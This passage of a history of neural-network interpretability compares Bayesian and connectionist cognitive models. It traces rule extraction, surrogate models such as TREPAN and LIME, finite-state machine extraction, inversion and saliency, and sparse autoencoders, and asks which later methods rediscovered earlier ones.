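| After one Dalmatian | 36% | 64% |
| After three Dalmatians | 93% | 7% |

If a learner hears a new word used for three Dalmatians in a row, the word probably means Dalmatian, because seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if it meant any dog. Xu and Tenenbaum found that children and adults narrowed the meaning of a word in much this way after three similar examples.

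The 93 percent applies to a hypothesis that the modeler named at the start, so nobody has to examine this model afterwards to find out what it has learned. In a trained network, the corresponding knowledge would be a change in many weights, and someone would have to work out what the change meant.

McCloskey's question about which properties matter is also easier to answer here. Suppose the speaker named whichever animals walked past, rather than picking examples based on what "fep" means. Both hypotheses then predict the name equally well for a Dalmatian, so the probabilities stay at 10 and 90 percent however many Dalmatians appear. The narrowing therefore depends on an assumption about how the speaker picks examples, and an experimenter can test whether people make that assumption.

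The drawback of this clarity is that the modeler also supplies the list of possible meanings. The model explains how a child might choose between "Dalmatian" and "dog" but not how the child came to have those two ideas. Hinton's family-tree network, by contrast, learned to encode generation without being given that concept. Some Bayesian models do learn new structures, but usually from a family the modeler has defined.

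In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) attributed the growing prominence of Bayesian models largely to mathematical advances that let researchers get predictions from complicated probabilistic models. They criticized much of this research for trying to explain behavior from rational principles alone, without considering mental processes. If they were right about the cause, Bayesian models spread mainly because researchers could do more with them, and the difficulty of interpreting networks was at most a secondary reason.

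### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a pair of articles by leading researchers from the two camps. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) proposed studying the mind from the top down. Researchers should first identify the ideal solution to a problem that people face, such as learning a word from a few examples, then look for mental procedures that approximate it, and finally for the brain mechanisms that carry out those procedures. Griffiths and his coauthors called this "function-first" and contrasted it with the "mechanism-first" approach of many connectionists, who begin with what neural processes can do.

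In *Letting structure emerge* (2010), McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues replied that the hypotheses in a Bayesian model might not correspond to anything in a person's head. They compared the mind to an anthill. Ants move grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and the elaborate tunnels are a by-product, so a researcher who looked for the blueprint that the ants seem to have followed would be wasting time.

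McClelland and colleagues made the same point about language. A Bayesian model of speech might assign each sound to one of a fixed set of categories, but real sounds vary by degree. English speakers pronounce hardly any "t" in "softly" and more of one in "swiftly". A network's hidden units can represent a partly pronounced "t". McClelland and colleagues saw this lack of fixed categories as an advantage over models built from named parts, but it is also much of the reason networks are hard to interpret.

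One of their two main examples was a mistake that babies make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under lid A, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it under lid B while the baby watches. After a delay, babies of eight to ten months often reach for A anyway. One explanation is that they lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues preferred a model of reaching, in which the memory of earlier reaches toward A gradually overcomes the sight of the toy at B during the delay. This model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes reach back to A even when there was no toy, which a belief about the toy can't explain.

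The example is persuasive about babies but less persuasive about Bayesian models, because McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that Bayesian researchers had not focused on this task. It is also poor support for interpreting trained networks, because the modelers built each unit in the reaching model to stand for a direction of reach, and nobody has to discover what the units mean. So a psychologist could reject Bayesian models and still have no trained hidden units to interpret.

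The two sides were less opposed than their labels made them seem. McClelland and colleagues agreed that probability was important and denied that they wanted to work only from the bottom up. But the two sides disagreed about where to begin, and this affected how much interpretation a researcher had to do. A researcher who begins with the ideal solution can publish a complete account of a task and leave the mechanism for later, while one who begins with a trained network has no explanation until they understand the network.

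### Counting topics in cognitive science

There is good evidence that cognitive scientists shifted from neural networks to probability, at least at one large conference. In 1988 Smolensky described connectionism as "a movement so vigorous" that it was changing the character of the Cognitive Science Society's meetings. In *Topics and Trends in Cognitive Science (2000-2017)*, Rothe, Rich and Li (2018) later analyzed 6,920 papers from those meetings. They used a topic model, as other researchers had done for NIPS papers, and let the words in each topic change from year to year.

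The topic labeled "probabilistic modeling" more than doubled its share between 2000 and 2017 and became the largest of the 20 topics. Within it, "Bayesian" and "prior" were among the words that grew most. The topic labeled "neural network" shrank, then began to recover near the end of the period.

The neural-network topic also changed in content. "Connectionist", "unit", "input" and "weight" became less common, while "neuron" and "brain" became more common. Rothe and colleagues listed the topic's most typical paper for each year from 2000 to 2005 and from 2012 to 2017. The paper for 2005 was "A Connectionist Implementation of Identical Elements", while the one for 2017 was about a small circuit of neurons that could make decisions. Apparently, some of the researchers still working on networks were modeling the brain in more detail and had less use for abstract hidden units.

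These results begin in 2000, so they can't show when the decline started. They also measure shares, which always add up to 100 percent, so when one topic's share grows, others must shrink even if researchers write as many papers on them as before. Nor do the results show how many authors looked inside their networks, because a paper that only reported how well a network read words would count the same as one that analyzed its hidden units.

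Specialists in language describe the same shift. Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, in *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, wrote that networks surged in popularity in the 1990s and were "somewhat overshadowed" by probabilistic models from the early 21st century. But psychologists had not abandoned networks. The same review describes a long series of network models from the 2000s and 2010s, on problems such as how babies find the boundaries between words. Seidenberg (2007), in *Connectionist Models of Reading*, reported that reading researchers had used network models extensively since the late 1980s.

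### Rogers and McClelland on how concepts develop

One of the most influential analyses of hidden units, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's *Semantic Cognition* (2004), came out after such research had declined in machine learning. It used a network that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had devised, and McClelland and colleagues made the same network their other main example in 2010. The network receives the name of a living thing, such as "canary", together with a context, such as "can", and has to turn on the right properties, such as "fly" and "sing". The simplest version learned about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish.

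Rogers and McClelland recorded the hidden patterns at several points in training. At first the patterns for all eight things were similar. Then the patterns for plants separated from those for animals. Later, birds separated from fish and trees from flowers, and the individual species separated last. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

The analysis gave a reason for this order. Animals share a set of properties that plants lack, such as having skin and being able to move. Training on any animal therefore changes the weights in much the same direction, and the changes add up quickly. Only the canary can sing, so much less of the training helps the network tell the canary from the robin.

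This explanation goes a long way toward meeting McCloskey's objection. It relies on gradual learning and on how properties go together in the training examples, not on the exact number of hidden units. Psychologists can also test it, since children whose experience contained different patterns should learn the distinctions in a different order. Rogers and McClelland used the same simple network to explain other findings, such as why some groups of things seem to form natural categories and others don't.

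They reached this explanation by following whole patterns over time rather than labeling single hidden units. This method suits distributed representations, and its results depend less on the chance details of one training run. Waskan notes that networks with different random starting weights often learn to group their inputs in similar ways, even when their individual units and weights look very different.

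The network was tiny, however, and its designers had chosen the properties of each living thing, whereas a child has to work out from sights and sounds that canaries have skin. The analysis shows how concepts could separate once the properties are available, but not where the properties come from.

### Dawson's networks for logic and music

Other psychologists did study single units, and some redesigned the units to make this easier. Michael Dawson and his colleagues at the University of Alberta used what they called value units. An ordinary unit turns on when its total input is high enough and stays on for any higher total. A value unit turns on only when the total is close to a particular value, μ:

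activity = e^(−π(total − μ)²)

A value unit's activity is 1 when its total input equals μ, 0.46 when the total is 0.5 away, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. Many unrelated combinations of inputs can turn an ordinary unit fully on, as long as their total is high enough. The cases that turn on a value unit all have nearly the same total, so they are more likely to have something definite in common.

In 1995 Istvan Berkeley, Dawson and three others used such units in a network that sorted simple logical arguments by type and judged whether each was valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted its activity for every argument as a dot, and the dots often fell into separate bands. The arguments in a band usually shared features, such as containing the same connective. By combining the bands from different units, the researchers could describe how the network recognized each type of argument, and these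 descriptions looked much like the rules in a logic textbook.

Two years later, Dawson, David Medler and Berkeley used this kind of analysis to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They accepted that the inside of a network could look very much like a symbolic system, but argued that it could still lead to a new psychological theory because the network had learned its rules and the researchers had not built them in.

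The group later turned to music. In *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, Dawson (2018) argued that a network learning a task should not be surprising, since networks are known to be powerful. Only its method can be surprising, and finding the method requires interpretation. One of his networks learned to distinguish four kinds of three-note chord. Its hidden units treated certain notes as equivalent. For example, a unit might give equal weights to C, E and G♯, which are spaced four semitones apart, so it would respond the same way to any of them. Dawson called such groups "strange circles". Ordinary music theory does not classify chords this way, so the network had found a correct method that a musician would be unlikely to suggest.

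A result like this could justify the extra work of using a network. It is weaker evidence about people, because listeners may not recognize chords the way the network does. Dawson presented his findings as possibilities for psychologists to consider.

Dawson also made his networks as easy to interpret as he could. He gave each one the fewest hidden units that could learn its task, and a network for sorting 12 kinds of four-note chord needed only seven. He chose tasks from established music theory partly because the theory helped him recognize what the units were doing. He reported that different networks trained on the same task repeatedly developed similar structures, and that students in his course found them too, but he didn't say how many networks he had compared. Because he used such small networks and chose tasks he had a theory for, it is hard to know whether his methods would work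 on a network of ordinary size.

Dawson lists 11 papers from 1997 to 2008 in which his group interpreted networks of value units. Ten of them appeared in 2000 or later, which doesn't fit the idea that psychologists lost interest in the 1990s. But he also remarks that detailed interpretations are rare in research on music and networks, so his group may have kept the method going without many others taking it up.

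### Bowers and the grandmother cell

Psychologists also continued to argue about what a single unit can represent. In *Psychological Review* in 2009, Jeffrey Bowers defended the idea of the grandmother cell, a neuron that stands for one thing, such as a person's grandmother. Most connectionists thought that the brain used distributed representations, in which each neuron helps to represent many things. Bowers cited recordings of neurons that responded to one person or object out of the many shown. He also noted that some trained networks develop highly selective hidden units, so learning doesn't always lead to the distributed codes connectionists expected.

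Plaut and McClelland replied the following year, as did the neuroscientists Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman. Both pairs argued that a selective neuron may still take part in representing many things. Suppose a person knows 10,000 things, a neuron responds to ten of them, and researchers show pictures of 100 chosen at random. The neuron will usually respond to none of the pictures, but if it does respond, there is a better than 95 percent chance that it will respond to exactly one, and so look like a grandmother cell. Bowers answered that his critics were treating the theory as if it required a neuron to respond to only one thing, when a neuron might respond weakly to similar things and still represent only one.

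The objection about testing too few cases applies at least as well to artificial networks. A researcher who labels a hidden unit after seeing what activates it has tested only some of the possible inputs. This is a minor problem for a network with eight living things, because the researcher can test them all, but a serious one for a network that takes in photographs or ordinary sentences.

The dispute also reached the Cognitive Science Society. In Rothe and colleagues' list, the most typical paper on neural networks for 2012 was "How many Neurons for your Grandmother".

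### Losing contact with machine learning

In the 1980s, the same people often worked on both machine learning and cognitive modeling. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, was both a contribution to machine learning and a proposal about how minds represent relationships. Hinton recalled that by the late 1990s, psychologists still used backpropagation but most machine-learning researchers did not. Psychologists could publish findings about hidden units in psychology journals, but few machine-learning researchers had networks to which those findings might apply.

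Cognitive science was becoming less interdisciplinary. Gentner (2010) counted the authors in two issues of the journal *Cognitive Science* from each decade since 1978. Psychologists' share had grown so much that she joked that they would complete their "conquest" of the field by 2038. Two issues per decade is a small sample, and the count does not single out neural network research, but it suggests that computer scientists had become less likely to publish where psychologists would read them.

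The two fields stayed in contact, but more of that contact now involved probabilistic models. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, for instance, helped develop topic models, which are probabilistic models of text. In 2005, a young researcher could work on both minds and machines using Bayesian models, without ever training a neural network.

When neural networks became popular again in machine learning, psychologists were slow to adopt the new ones. Frank and colleagues noted, after deep learning had succeeded, that cognitive modeling had mostly not caught up and that its most influential networks were still of the traditional kind. Dawson's 2018 book cites 13 works as examples of how to interpret a network, the newest from 2011. They include Hinton's family trees, Omlin and Giles on finite-state machines, and Baesens and colleagues on credit scoring, so Dawson knew the older engineering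 literature well.

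## What deep learning researchers kept, reinvented or did differently

When interpretation became a large field again in the 2010s, several of its methods looked much like methods from the 1980s and 1990s. Deep learning researchers forgot and reinvented the older work less often than this resemblance suggests. Some later papers cited the older ones and built on them, and at least one arrived at a similar idea in a different way.

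A method counts as a rediscovery only if the procedure is the same in substance as an earlier one, the later paper does not cite the earlier work, and knowing that work would have saved the later researchers effort. The last condition rules out ideas so simple that looking them up takes longer than thinking of them.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. TREPAN, the 1995 program that grows a decision tree from a network's answers, produces surrogates. So does LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one prediction at a time:

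1. Describe the case by parts that a person can understand, such as the words in an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Get the model's answer for every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Choose a few parts, such as six or ten, and find the weighted sum of them that best matches the model's answers.

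The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes:

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model, and π_x measures how close each copy is to the case *x*. L is the disagreement between *f* and *g* near that case, and Ω is the complexity of *g*, such as the number of words it uses. Researchers in the 1990s similarly judged extracted rules by their length and their fidelity to the network, and Ribeiro and colleagues kept the word "fidelity".

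LIME and TREPAN both treat the model as a black box, generate new cases, and learn from the model's outputs for them. TREPAN grows one tree for all cases, while LIME fits a new formula for each. LIME's approach avoids the problem Thrun had with his robot arm, where thousands of rules still didn't cover every position. A short formula can be accurate near one case even if no short formula describes the whole model.

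A weighted sum, however, can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise. If the four possible cases (both words, either one alone, or neither) count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each word a weight of 0.5. The explanation presents each word as evidence by itself, although neither affects the model's output unless the other is present. A TREPAN tree could represent the condition exactly.

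Ribeiro and colleagues cite Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN paper, so LIME is not a rediscovery of TREPAN. They list the paper as an example of a common approach, and argue that a surrogate for the whole model has trouble staying accurate near any particular case.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, also tested its explanations on people, which researchers in the 1990s rarely did. One experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The participants, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, saw ten of its predictions. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and the flaw was obvious, but it measured whether people understood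 the model, which counting the rules in an explanation does not.

A year later, Frosst and Hinton's *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) came closer to repeating TREPAN. They trained a decision tree on a network's answers and called this a "novel way" to combine accuracy with interpretability. Their 16 references include neither TREPAN nor any other rule extraction work from the 1990s.

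Each question in their tree multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. This lets them adjust the whole tree at once by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, whereas TREPAN chooses one question at a time. They trained the tree on a mixture of the correct answers and the network's probabilities for each class.

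| | TREPAN | LIME | Soft decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The whole model | One prediction | The whole task |
| Source of extra cases | Made up for each question | Altered copies of one case | None needed |
| Form of the explanation | Tree of M-of-N questions | Weighted sum of a few parts | Tree of weighted sums of all inputs |
| Main tests | Accuracy, fidelity, size | Experiments with people | Accuracy |

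On the MNIST digits, the soft tree was 94.45 percent accurate when Frosst and Hinton trained it on the correct answers alone, and 96.76 percent accurate when they also used the answers of a neural network, which was itself 99.21 percent accurate. Adding the network's answers therefore closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network. On a data set of letters, it closed only about a sixth of the gap, raising the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, compared with 95.9 percent for a group of networks. By the same measure, TREPAN had closed between 29 and 80 percent of the gap between C4.5's trees and the networks.

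The soft tree is also harder to read. Explaining how it classified one digit takes eight questions, each with a weight for each of the 784 pixels. Frosst and Hinton displayed the weights as pictures, and some made sense. One question near the bottom of a smaller tree was whether there was ink in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8.

They did not measure how often the tree agreed with the network, which is reasonable because they proposed using the tree in place of the network. In Zhou's terms, they used the network to extract a readable model and did not try to explain the network.

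Knowing about TREPAN would probably not have helped Frosst and Hinton much. They already had the idea of training one model on another's answers, from work on making models smaller that they cite from 2006 and 2015. They also mention that few training examples reach the lower parts of a tree. TREPAN deals with this by making extra examples, but it generates the value of each input separately, which for a photograph would produce random noise. Frosst and Hinton suggested making the extra examples with a generative model, which can produce realistic images.

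"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) justified using a tree on the grounds that the effect of one hidden unit depends on all the others in its layer, so it seemed "wise to abandon" explaining a deep network's decisions unit by unit. Thrun and Craven had said much the same about distributed representations in the 1990s. The conclusion is striking because Hinton had helped to start this research in 1986 by labelling the hidden units of his family-tree network.

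### Finite-state machines

Weiss and colleagues released their method for extracting finite-state machines in 2017 and published it at ICML in 2018. They cite Omlin and Giles, Jacobsson's review and several other early papers, and use the search from the Giles algorithm as one part of a larger procedure.

The rest comes from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question: whether a string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct. A trained network can answer the first kind by classifying the string. It can't answer the second, so Weiss and colleagues found a way to approximate the answer:

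1. L* asks the network about individual strings until it can propose a machine.
2. The program treats all the network's hidden patterns as a single region. It uses the Giles search to build a second, cruder machine, and follows both machines in parallel.
3. If the two machines conflict, the program finds strings that expose the conflict and runs them through the network.
4. If L*'s machine is wrong about a string, the program returns that string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, so the program splits it and repeats the search.
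5. The process ends when the two machines agree or time runs out.

In the Giles algorithm, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. In the newer method, each split after the first adds one region, however many hidden units there are. The method chooses where to split using a support vector machine, one of the models that helped displace neural networks in the 1990s.

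Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, which Blair and Pollack had also used, and recovered the correct machine each time in under two seconds. They then tried their method on 54 networks with layers of 50 to 500 hidden units, trained on random languages that needed five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, it recovered exactly the right language for 36.

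They also ran the old method on their networks, dividing each hidden unit's range into only two intervals. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete machine, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. Jacobsson had complained in 2005 that nobody compared different ways of dividing up the hidden patterns. This experiment made such a comparison, on networks far larger than the eight-unit ones Omlin and Giles had used.

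The purpose had also changed. Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the language, so they were pleased that their machines were more accurate than the networks. Weiss and colleagues looked for places where the network was wrong. One of their networks had learned to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. They used their method to find, within seconds, that the network also accepted "25.net", which isn't an email address.

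The method works badly on networks like that one. The extracted machine kept growing, and after three minutes it had 134 states and was barely better than guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could describe what the network had learned. Blair and Pollack had found this on a smaller scale, when some of their networks learned every training string without becoming finite-state machines.

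The newer method is therefore not a rediscovery of the Giles algorithm, but one part of it resembles Jacobsson's CrySSMEx. Both start with a single state or region and split it only when it covers patterns that behave differently. Weiss and colleagues cite Jacobsson's 2005 review but not the paper on CrySSMEx, which came out a year later. They wrote that earlier ways of dividing the hidden patterns could not detect when a division was too coarse. That is true of the two approaches they describe, but CrySSMEx could. Knowing about CrySSMEx might have saved them some work on splitting, though it had no equivalent of L* and relied on recorded data.

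### Adjusting the input instead of the weights

Carried one step further down, the calculation in backpropagation gives the effect of a small change in each input on the network's error. Researchers can then keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the network gives a chosen answer:

training: w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

inversion: x ← x − η × ∂E/∂x

Here *E* is the error, *w* a weight, *x* an input, and η the step size. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, called this method "inversion" and recommended it for examining networks. They tried it on networks that recognized handwritten digits.

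In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used a similar procedure on deep networks, which became known as activation maximization. It adjusts the input to make a chosen unit as active as possible. For a single unit with output *y*, the two procedures are almost identical. If the target is 1, the error is E = ½(y − 1)², and the chain rule gives:

−∂E/∂x = (1 − y) × ∂y/∂x

Since *y* is always below 1 for the units of that period, the factor (1 − y) is positive. Inversion therefore moves the input in the direction that increases the unit's activity fastest, and only the step size differs. To apply inversion to a hidden unit, a researcher can ignore the layers above and treat that unit as the output.

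By 1989 people had invented this procedure at least twice. In a history posted to an online newsgroup, Linden (1992) credited it to Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper. Williams had inverted a network trained on the NETtalk data that same year, and others, including Linden and Kindermann, had the idea independently. Research on interpreting networks was growing at the time, so people can repeat each other's work even when a field isn't in decline.

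Anyone with a working backpropagation program can invert a network by changing a few lines of code, so knowing the earlier papers would save little programming. The warnings in those papers might have been more useful. Linden and Kindermann pointed out that many different inputs can produce the same output, and that the result of an inversion depends on where the search starts. Frosst and Hinton made the same objection to activation maximization 28 years later. Linden also described using inversion to find inputs near the boundary between two classes, so that a person could label them correctly and add them to the training data. Deep learning researchers later did something similar with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

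Saliency maps use the same derivatives without adjusting the input. Karen Simonyan and two colleagues introduced them in 2013 to show which pixels matter most when a network classifies a photograph. The map is brightest where a small change in a pixel would most affect the score for a class. In 1994 Jacek Zurada and colleagues had used derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, but they combined the results over the whole training set and removed the inputs with the least effect. Averages can hide what is important in a single case. In photographs of animals, for example, no one pixel is important every time, because the animal can be anywhere in the picture.

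| Earlier work | Later work | What they share | Rediscovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN (1995) | LIME (2016) | Learning a readable model from a black box's answers | No, LIME's inventors cite TREPAN |
| TREPAN (1995) | Soft decision trees (2017) | Training a tree on a network's answers | Partly, since the idea arrived by another route |
| Giles algorithm (1991) | Weiss and colleagues (2018) | Searching through regions of hidden patterns | No, they cite the search and reuse it |
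| CrySSMEx (2006) | Weiss and colleagues (2018) | Splitting a region only when its patterns behave differently | Partly, since it is one component |
| Inversion (1986, 1989) | Activation maximization (2009) | Following derivatives to a new input | Possibly, but it would have saved little work |
| Sensitivity analysis (1994) | Saliency maps (2013) | Measuring each input's effect by its derivative | Possibly, but the purposes differ |

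"Possibly" is the strongest verdict that similar formulas can support, since they don't show what the later researchers knew.

### How older work dropped out of view

The three later papers on surrogates and finite-state machines differed widely in how much older work they cited. References more than ten years old made up 5 of 29 in the LIME paper, 3 of 16 in Frosst and Hinton's, and 14 of 22 in Weiss and colleagues'. Weiss and colleagues probably cited more old work because they drew on the theory of finite-state machines, where a 1987 algorithm was still standard.

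The proportions for the LIME and soft-tree papers are ordinary. Janvijay Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 62 percent of the papers cited in language-processing research were from the previous five years, and only about 17 percent were more than ten years old. A researcher in a fast-moving field in 2017 would therefore have been unlikely to cite a paper from 1995 on almost any subject, including those where research had never declined.

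Changes in vocabulary made old work harder to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database with no limit on dates. Their earliest result for "explainable artificial intelligence" was from 2004, and their earliest for "interpretable machine learning" or "interpretable artificial intelligence" was from 2006. By then researchers had published dozens of methods for explaining neural networks, but under the name "rule extraction". Craven had presented TREPAN as a way to describe a network "or any other learned model", but people looking later for methods that work on any model would have searched for "model-agnostic".

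The older papers were also scattered, so people who read only the main machine-learning conferences were unlikely to come across all of them. Linden wrote his history because someone at Carnegie Mellon University had asked the newsgroup for papers on inversion, only six years after Williams published the first one. His list included papers from an Austrian artificial-intelligence conference and a parallel-computing journal, as well as a robotics working paper.

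A lack of software is a weaker explanation. Craven and Shavlik put TREPAN online, and by 2000 there was a version for Windows as well as Unix, with an example data set. By 1995 a neural network simulator from the University of Stuttgart had inversion built in. These programs were available, but researchers twenty years later would have had to rewrite them to work with deep networks.

Researchers who stayed in the field probably passed on its knowledge most reliably. Lee Giles was still publishing on extraction from recurrent networks in 2017, and Weiss and colleagues cite that work. Peter Tiňo, another early researcher on recurrent networks, helped write *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020), which ranks logical rules as the clearest type of explanation. Rule extraction from feedforward networks lost more of its researchers. Mark Craven moved into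 biostatistics, and Sebastian Thrun became known for robotics.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the present-day effort to reverse-engineer networks, has drawn the sharpest accusations of reinvention. In a series of posts in 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper argued that people in this field were repeating older work, sometimes under new names. One example was "polysemanticity", the term for a single hidden unit responding to several unrelated things. Other researchers had been studying this problem as "entanglement".

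In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe traced the dispute to a division between two communities, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarize the history. Mechanistic interpretability began with networks that process images, and much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums. Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing, who study how computers handle human language, were developing their own ways to interpret networks. When the mechanistic researchers turned to language models, the language researchers accused them of "rediscovering" established methods. The mechanistic researchers replied that their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

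Most of this argument was about recent work. One of the disputed methods was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's hidden activity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this research flourished between 2016 and 2019. If mechanistic researchers overlooked it, the decline of interpretation around 2000 can't explain why, because the papers were only a few years old and the people who wrote them were still active.

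Defenders of the new research point to the size of the networks, the use of interventions, and methods that learn features automatically. The difference in size is real but doesn't by itself make the research original. The networks that Tzeng and Ma drew in 2005 had thousands of connections at most, while current language models have billions. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that such models have millions of units and that researchers have no accepted way to decide which ones to examine. Researchers already had this problem in the 1990s, though it is harder now.

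A more important change is that many people now use the same network. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers before 2012 usually built a new model for each study and didn't share it. An explanation of such a network interested few people besides the person who had trained it, whereas a finding about a widely used language model can matter to anyone who relies on it.

Interventions change a network's hidden activity to see what happens to its output. Mueller and colleagues define the effect of a hidden unit *z* as:

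effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *m* is a measure of the output for the input *x*, z₁ is the unit's normal activity, and z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it. In the 1986 symmetry network, for example, both hidden units are off and the output is 1 when the input pattern is symmetrical. Forcing one hidden unit on drops the output to 0, so the effect is 1. This confirms that the unit's activity suppresses the output, which clustering or a correlation could only suggest.

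Some researchers in the 1990s already intervened on networks, so Mueller and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that researchers had not yet taken up such methods. In 1996, David Plaut and his coauthors removed hidden units from their reading network to find out which words it would then misread, and others removed units to make networks smaller. But removing a unit shows only that the network needs it. Researchers now often replace a unit's activity with its activity for another input, which can show what information the unit carries. If giving the unit its activity from a sentence about several dogs makes a model use a plural verb in a sentence about one dog, the unit probably helps to carry grammatical number.

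Learned sparse features are the best argument that the field has done something new, because they address distributed representations, which defeated decompositional methods. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts instead of describing each hidden unit. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of hidden activity *h* as a sum of a few directions *d*, chosen from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

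Here f_i is the strength of feature *i*, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy of the pattern but penalizes using many features at once. For example, two hidden units can represent three features if the features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit helps represent all three features, so a label for that unit would mean little. But if only one feature is present at a time, the pattern (−1, 1.74) must be the second feature with a strength of 2.

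Craven warned in 1996 that networks often used many hidden units for a smaller number of features. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually assume the opposite, that a large network has more features than units. Both problems make single units hard to label, but the second is worse for anyone writing one rule per unit, because there are too few units for each feature to have its own.

Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. NIPS hosted its workshop on rule extraction the same year, so researchers could in principle have combined the two subjects then. The recent advance was to apply sparse coding to the hidden activity of large networks, and by mid-2024 researchers were doing so in models with billions of weights. Because these researchers acknowledge where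 the mathematics came from, this is a case of building on older work from another field.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Finite-state machines have become harder to extract from the most important networks. Most language models are now transformers, which use earlier words directly instead of carrying one hidden pattern from each word to the next, so the Giles search has no obvious set of states to divide up. A complete machine would also need a transition from every state for each of a language model's tens of thousands of possible symbols. According to Barez and colleagues, the closest modern parallel is the search for circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a particular task. The aim is similar, but a circuit describes connections inside the network rather than how its state changes over time, as a finite-state machine does.

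Surrogate models are still common, and researchers still question them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, which are easy to overlook because the output is a tidy list of weights. For instance, LIME makes altered copies of the input at random, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

Some theorists have returned to looking inside the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed does not grow exponentially. It is faster than any known method that, like TREPAN, relies only on data or queries. Its speed depends on the assumption that the network's hidden activity already represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form, so the result is most useful if trained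 networks turn out to meet that assumption. Towell and Shavlik's method also needed a favorable kind of network.

Researchers also build surrogates for parts of a network. A transcoder, for example, imitates one layer but uses more features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can trace a computation through transcoders more easily than through the original layers. This brings back the question of fidelity, because a clear account of the replacement may not be true of the network. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

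Their survey also covers training methods that make networks easier to interpret, such as keeping most of the weights at zero. Craven and Shavlik tried something similar in 1993. Craven later objected that such methods don't explain the ordinary networks people use, and that objection still applies.

Some of the features that sparse autoencoders learn never become active, and others duplicate each other. A feature can split into narrower ones, so that no single feature stands for the general concept. Training a second autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features. Breiman described the same problem in 2001 with repeated runs of a small network. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for testing claims about what a network has learned, which suggests that the field still lacks the agreed evaluations that Jacobsson and Diederich asked for.

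Recent histories differ on how much of this earlier work is relevant. Davies and Khakzar begin with deep learning and leave out the 1990s, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace mechanistic interpretability back to work on image networks. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), which covers models that combine networks with decision trees, cites several early papers on rule extraction, including work by Thrun and by Towell and Shavlik. Mueller and colleagues include both hidden-unit analysis and rule extraction. Barez and colleagues count Hinton's family trees and the Giles algorithm as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, but their opening history doesn't mention extracting rules from feedforward networks, the larger branch of rule extraction in the 1990s.
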